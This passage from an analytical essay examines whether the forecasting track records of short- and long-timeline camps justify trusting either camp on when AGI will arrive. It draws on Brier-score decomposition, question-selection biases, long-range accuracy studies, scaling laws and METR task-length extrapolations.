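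Averaging partly explains the tie. The experts' average Brier score on the four benchmarks was about 0.24 better than the superforecasters'. If both groups had given the same probabilities on the other 34 questions, the gap over all 38 would have shrunk to about 0.025, but the likelihood ratio would not have changed, because a question on which both groups give the same probability multiplies the odds by 1. The groups did differ on some of the 34, however, and the experts' worse forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture count against them in either calculation if the onlooker thinks those subjects matter.

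Selection may also have affected which questions are in the group of four. The Mathematical Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win a gold medal, as a chart from the Forecasting Research Institute shows, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. If AI had failed that July, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have earned no credit for their doubts. Leaving the question out reduces the ratio from 65 to 1 to about 17 to 1, or to 2.6 to 1 if the remaining three count as one event. In the example, this lowers the combined forecast by about two percentage points if the results are independent and by about one if they count as one event, so this selection effect hardly matters.

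### Questions that favour one side

Benchmark questions have mostly favoured people who expect rapid progress, although the survey's respondents and *AI 2027* both predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. Survey respondents with earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but they didn't score better. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for those with dates after 2030, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. This small gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

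Questions about how people use AI are expected to favour sceptics. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming impressive as fast as short-timeline people predict, but useful only as fast as long-timeline people predict. The survey's result on public concern fits this, since respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual figure.

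The revenue result doesn't fit. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. The LEAP experts' forecast for AI-assisted work was also too low. Sceptics have done better on slower and broader measures, such as employment and economic growth. "Adoption" covers all of these, so a scorer could make either camp win by choosing the measure.

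Famous public claims favour sceptics much more clearly, with a one-in-five hit rate in AI Forecast Ledger. But a claim that something will happen by a certain date can be marked wrong once that date passes, while a claim that it won't happen for a long time may stay open for years. The ledger's open entries include Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is a decade away, which can't be fully confirmed until the mid-2030s. They also include three forecasts rated as on track, including one about a superhuman coder. The one-in-five rate excludes all of these.

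Records of long-range forecasts have the opposite problem. An early breakthrough in 2026 can show that a median date of 2054 was too late, but no one can show that it was too early until 2054. The long-range forecasts that have already resolved will therefore make the forecasters look too cautious. The remedy for both problems is to score what each person said about a fixed date, whether or not the event had happened by then.

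### Who writes the questions

People usually write questions about the developments they think matter. The newsletter publisher AI Digest worked with the AI Futures Project on a survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the survey covers "the developments that we think are most important to track", which are benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Epoch AI describes the 2025 questions as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automating AI research causes a surge in AI's abilities. About half of those questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research.

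A long-timeline forecaster might have asked whether AI could run a small business for a year or replace a company's accountants, rather than asking about benchmarks. Using benchmarks was an honest choice, since they are easy to measure and the writers stated their purpose, but it makes a good score on the survey weaker evidence for a sceptic who doubts that benchmarks matter. The short-timeline respondents still had no significant advantage, even on questions that came from their side of the debate.

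Whether a question can be scored sometimes depends on outsiders' decisions. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could persuade people, and the median respondent gave that a 40% chance. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so none of the forecasts on that question could be scored.

Forecasters also often choose which questions to answer. Every question in the 2026 survey is optional. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studied users of a public forecasting site, notes that people can get better Brier scores by picking easier questions. The usual correction is to take each person's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it and divide by the spread of those scores. Someone who averages 0.06 on questions where others average 0.05 then ranks below someone who averages 0.20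 where others average 0.25. This adjusts for difficulty, but it can't correct for questions that nobody wrote.

Question writers also prefer questions that resolve soon. As Alexander notes, researchers don't want to wait fifty years for a result, and people who bet on prediction markets don't want to wait that long for their money. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists timely resolution as one of the main qualities of a good question. Another is that better research and judgement should consistently lead to better forecasts, which rules out dice rolls and short-term share prices. Both are sensible criteria for measuring general skill, but a question can meet them and still provide no evidence about AGI.

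When a set includes both short and long questions, the short ones resolve first. Good Judgment complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a stake in this, because the benchmark compares its forecasters with AI systems, but any young set of questions must lean the same way.

Short-range questions are especially unhelpful when the two sides agree about the near future, as experts and superforecasters did on many questions in the XPT. In a post about the tournament's lessons, Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute propose rewarding people for good questions as rigorously as for accurate forecasts. They describe early work on measuring how useful a question is, and a plan for opponents to agree in advance which short-range outcomes would change their minds. One measure of usefulness,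 the expected log likelihood ratio, is close to zero whenever the two sides nearly agree. If the camps chose questions this way before seeing any results, neither could later claim that the other had picked the questions to its own advantage.

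## Whether accuracy in past domains carries over to AGI arrival

Even a long record on independent questions that both camps had helped to choose would not cover AGI's arrival. Using it to weight the camps assumes transfer, meaning that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. Cooke's method makes the same assumption when it weights experts by their answers to seed questions. How safe the assumption is depends on how AGI differs from the questions already scored, and on what researchers found when they compared forecasts across horizons and subjects.

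### How AGI differs from the scored questions

AGI is further away than almost any event in past forecasting records. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, covers about four months and, as an article in the Hindustan Times notes, doesn't test forecasts over several years. How far ahead people can forecast also depends on the subject. Weather forecasts become random about fifteen days out, while astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead. Nobody knows where AI progress falls between these two.

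AGI is also a vaguer target than a tournament question. Muehlhauser's review of old forecasts for Open Philanthropy includes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and he asks what accuracy would count as reliable. An old forecast about machine intelligence poses the same problem for him, because a machine that beat people at chess might or might not satisfy it. Tournaments reward people for judging whether a precisely described event will happen, but an AGI forecaster also has to judge which of several loosely described events people will accept as AGI.

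Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust it. For a senator seeking re-election, they can count earlier senators. AGI has never happened, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as an attempt. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, assumes that every chance of success per attempt was equally plausible at the outset. After *n* failures, the probability of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

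*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If each of the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop counts as a failed attempt, AGI has a 10/81 ≈ 12% chance of arriving by 2036. If each researcher-year counts as an attempt, and the total ever worked doubles by 2036, the chance is about 50%. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried many such choices with more cautious starting assumptions and put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1% and 18%, with a central estimate of about 8%. So starting from the base rate doesn't settle most of what the camps disagree about.

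Finally, most of the resolved questions on AI's abilities concern benchmarks, whose tasks are short and well defined enough to score, whereas AGI would have to do whole jobs. Sarma and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so even a perfect record on them would mostly consist of short-range forecasts.

### Accuracy at longer range

The best evidence about superforecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, researchers from five universities competed, and about 1,600 people took part in the first two years, each answering at least 25 of hundreds of geopolitical questions. After each season, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, called roughly the top 2% of its members "superforecasters".

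In 2015, Barbara Mellers, a psychologist on the project, and her colleagues published an analysis of how well these people could tell events that would happen from events that would not. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Superforecasters also beat regular forecasters at 60 days, so their own accuracy fell with distance. In the AGI dispute, Kokotajlo's median of about mid-2029 is roughly three times as far away as 300 days, and the LEAP superforecasters' median of 2047 is about 25 times as far. The 2015 result doesn't show whether superforecasters keep their advantage that far ahead.

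One study does reach that far. Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Mellers, published *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) with Christopher Karvetski and other colleagues. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, which rarely change and so gave forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

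That last finding comes closest to showing that early accuracy predicts later accuracy. If it holds for AI, the experts' lead on the four XPT benchmarks is some reason to trust experts over generalists on longer AI questions too. But the pattern comes from two subjects, and a few events could reverse it. When Tetlock and his colleagues recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently, the specialists' lead grew if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The generalists also weren't superforecasters, since nobody had identified any in 1988. Even if AI experts are more accurate, that wouldn't favor the short camp, because the median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050.

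The XPT's own check on short-run scores and long-run beliefs found no correlation, but it concerned risk rather than AGI dates.

### Accuracy across subjects

In October 2026 the journal *PNAS* published the largest test so far of whether forecasts are reliable across subjects. The psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and from Metaculus. The data span ten years, twelve subjects and horizons from a few hours to several years, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Overall calibration was very good. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

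Good calibration appeared early, by the end of the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, but mainly because participants got better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The distinction matters for AGI, and the Brier score can show it. Sort a forecaster's *N* predictions into groups, where group *k* contains *nₖ* predictions with probability *pₖ* and a fraction *oₖ* of those events happened. If *ō* is the overall frequency, the average Brier score equals

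Σ*ₖ*(*nₖ*/*N*)(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² − Σ*ₖ*(*nₖ*/*N*)(*oₖ* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first term is the calibration error, the second is discrimination, and the third depends only on the questions. Suppose 30% of events happen. Someone who says 30% every time gets a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, and is right about both frequencies, gets 0.17. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates likelier events from less likely ones. A crowd that stays calibrated over several years may discriminate little better than the first forecaster, and in that case its record would not help anyone choose between 2029 and 2050.

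The overall result also depends heavily on subjects unlike AI. In an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Gilead said that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, and that forecasts of more distant events were less accurate.

The platforms were accurate on average but made consistent errors in some areas. They overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. The technology result seems to support the long camp, because crowds expected more to happen than did. But NEWSru.co.il doesn't report how many of the technology questions were about AI, and forecasting errors on AI benchmarks since 2022 have mostly been in the opposite direction. This may be because market questions are often about whether a company will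 launch a product by a certain date, and launches slip, while benchmark questions are about how good a system will be. If so, the study is a better guide to claims such as "agents will join the workforce this year" than to test scores.

The technology error may be slightly larger than it looks. Samples of resolved questions include events that happened ahead of schedule but miss the ones still pending. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on Metaculus. In its sample, 35 events (1.7%) had already resolved even though they were scheduled for after the data collection. Including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Gilead's team also used resolved questions, and if its sample included early successes, the true frequency of technology events was a little lower than it measured.

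Superforecasters still do well in politics. They and Polymarket forecast 16 US Senate races on the day before the November 2026 election, and Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. The company scored its own forecasters, and the 16 races belong to one election, but the result is consistent with a long record in politics. Crowd forecasting is less well established in other subjects. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that researchers doubt markets' forecasts of disease outbreaks. In May, for example, Polymarket traders gave a hantavirus pandemic a 19% chance after an outbreak on a cruise ship, and later cut it to 5%.

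AI forecasters are a clearer example of accuracy failing to carry over. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions about similar subjects. The tests were about a year old when the article appeared, and newer systems may do better.

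### Base rates and scaling trends

Superforecasters and experts underestimated AI in 2022 and, on most of the questions Todd checked, again in 2025. Treating these errors as one correlated failure doesn't explain why they happened. Both groups may have used a method that works in most fields but not in AI.

An example shows how the method can fail. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 4% to 8% to 16% in successive years. A forecaster who adds the average yearly gain of six percentage points predicts 22%. One who notices the doubling predicts 32%. One who knows that scores can't pass 100% draws a straight line through the log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, and predicts 29%. The first forecaster has used a real historical average but will predict too low a score for several years running. Todd admits he thought in percentage points, which is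 a similar mistake.

People who prefer trends have evidence from other technologies. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated each as a steady trend with random yearly shocks. If the shocks have variance σ² and a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

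σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first part comes from future shocks and the second from having estimated the trend imperfectly. Farmer and Lafond found that a slightly more elaborate version of this formula closely matched the actual errors in past data. So forecasters can extrapolate trends and calculate how reliable the forecasts are. But the formula also implies that they shouldn't extrapolate too far. With seven years of data, the typical error twenty years ahead is more than four times the typical error three years ahead, even if the trend never breaks.

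AI also has scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size or training and its performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text, was proportional to the training computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. Developers can plan the computation years ahead, because they have to order chips and build data centres. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends and scaling laws among the forecasting inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal".

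None of this gives a date for AGI. A scaling law predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it, but not the loss a model needs to run an accounts department. On the other reading of the misses, which starts from this gap, trend extrapolation beat base rates because the questions were about quantities with trends, and AGI isn't such a quantity.

### From task length to general work

METR's task lengths show the dispute most clearly, because longer tasks resemble work more than exam questions do. In May 2026, the best model completed tasks of about 3.1 hours 80% of the time. If task length doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* hours after *d* × log₂(*H*/3.1) months. The table shows the year when it would reach each of three guesses at the length AGI requires, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

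| Task length AGI requires | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2028 | 2029 | 2037 |
| One year of work | 2029 | 2031 | 2045 |
| Ten years of work | 2030 | 2033 | 2051 |

The LEAP experts' forecast for the end of 2026 implies a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, setting the threshold for AGI at ten years of work instead of one month delays its arrival by only about four years. This is a strong point for the short camp, because a forecaster can be vague about the threshold and still get an early date. Even with the most demanding threshold, AGI arrives as late as 2050 on this measure only if the pace slows to a doubling about every two years.

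A long-timeline forecaster can expect such a slowdown if money or electricity runs short, or can deny that the measure tracks general ability at all. Naam's comparison supports that denial, because tasks in real research at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than METR's chart implied. The chart may also omit some abilities, such as learning a job over months or interpreting vague instructions. If AGI needs an ability whose trend nobody has measured, the dates in the table are too early by an unknown amount.

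This reply is stronger because AGI has to do everything. Suppose AGI needs ten separate abilities, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that all ten arrive by then is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. If they always arrive together, it is 80%. Much of the disagreement could be about how correlated the abilities are. The four XPT benchmarks rose together, so they count for little more than one question in a forecasting record, but their joint rise is also evidence that AI abilities tend to arrive together. Someone who discounts the short camp's record because its questions were linked should therefore give more credit to its view of how AI improves. However, benchmarks cover the abilities that developers measure and train for, and the last ability AGI needs may be one that no benchmark covers.

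### Which record resembles AGI more closely

The short camp's best argument is that AGI will come from AI research, so forecasts of AI progress are the most relevant record. Elections and wars depend on rivals who can surprise one another, whereas a few companies are trying to build AGI with inputs that outsiders can count. Nuclear proliferation, where specialists did best over 25 years, also involved deliberate programmes with visible preparations. On this view, people who failed to notice AI's progress between 2022 and 2026 deserve less trust when they forecast its next ten years, however much they know about politics.

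The long-timeline camp can reply that test scores are only one ingredient of AGI, whose arrival also involves customers, prices, liability and a great many jobs. On that view, the most relevant track records are forecasts of technology reaching the market, where Gilead's team found that crowds expected too much, and forecasts of growth and employment, where caution has been right so far. A long-timeline forecaster may also have a good record on AI itself, having expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and offices to change slowly.

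The best comparison depends on the definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as a capability, so AI research is the natural comparison. LEAP's definition also requires AGI to be affordable and on sale, so the record of technology products matters more. This difference could explain a few years of the gap between the camps but not all of it, because AGI is unlikely to take decades to become affordable and available once the capability exists. The camps disagree more about whether the trends people have measured lead to the capability itself. Neither the long camp's record on adoption nor the short camp's record on benchmarks is much evidence about that.

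### Evidence that would separate the two readings

More benchmark results would help little, since both readings now predict high scores, but performance on long, untidy work would distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that longer timelines would need revising if AI systems could carry out software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automated more than half of AI research. If the short camp gave AI a 70% chance of doing such software projects by the end of 2028 and the long camp gave it 25%, success would favour the short camp by 2.8 to 1 and failure would favour the long camp by 2.5 to 1. If the short camp's figure were correct, the expected log likelihood ratio would be about 0.45, nearly five times that of a typical XPT benchmark question. The camps would have to agree in advance on what counts as doing a project without help.

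Researchers can also test whether accuracy carries over by using forecasts people have already made. The survey for 2025 asked the same people about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, so researchers could check whether those who did best on benchmarks also did best on the other topics. Luck would make the measured correlation smaller than the true one: if only 30% of the variation in each score reflects skill, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.15. That should still be detectable, because with 421 people answering every question, chance alone would usually produce a correlation below 0.10. If there were no correlation, it would be hard to argue that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to AGI when it doesn't carry over to revenue even over a single year.

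Astral Codex Ten describes a dream experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and ask it to forecast them. They could have such a system forecast many technologies decades ahead, once from base rates and once from trends, and compare the two methods without waiting until 2050. It would be hard to make sure that the system's training data contained nothing from after the cutoff.
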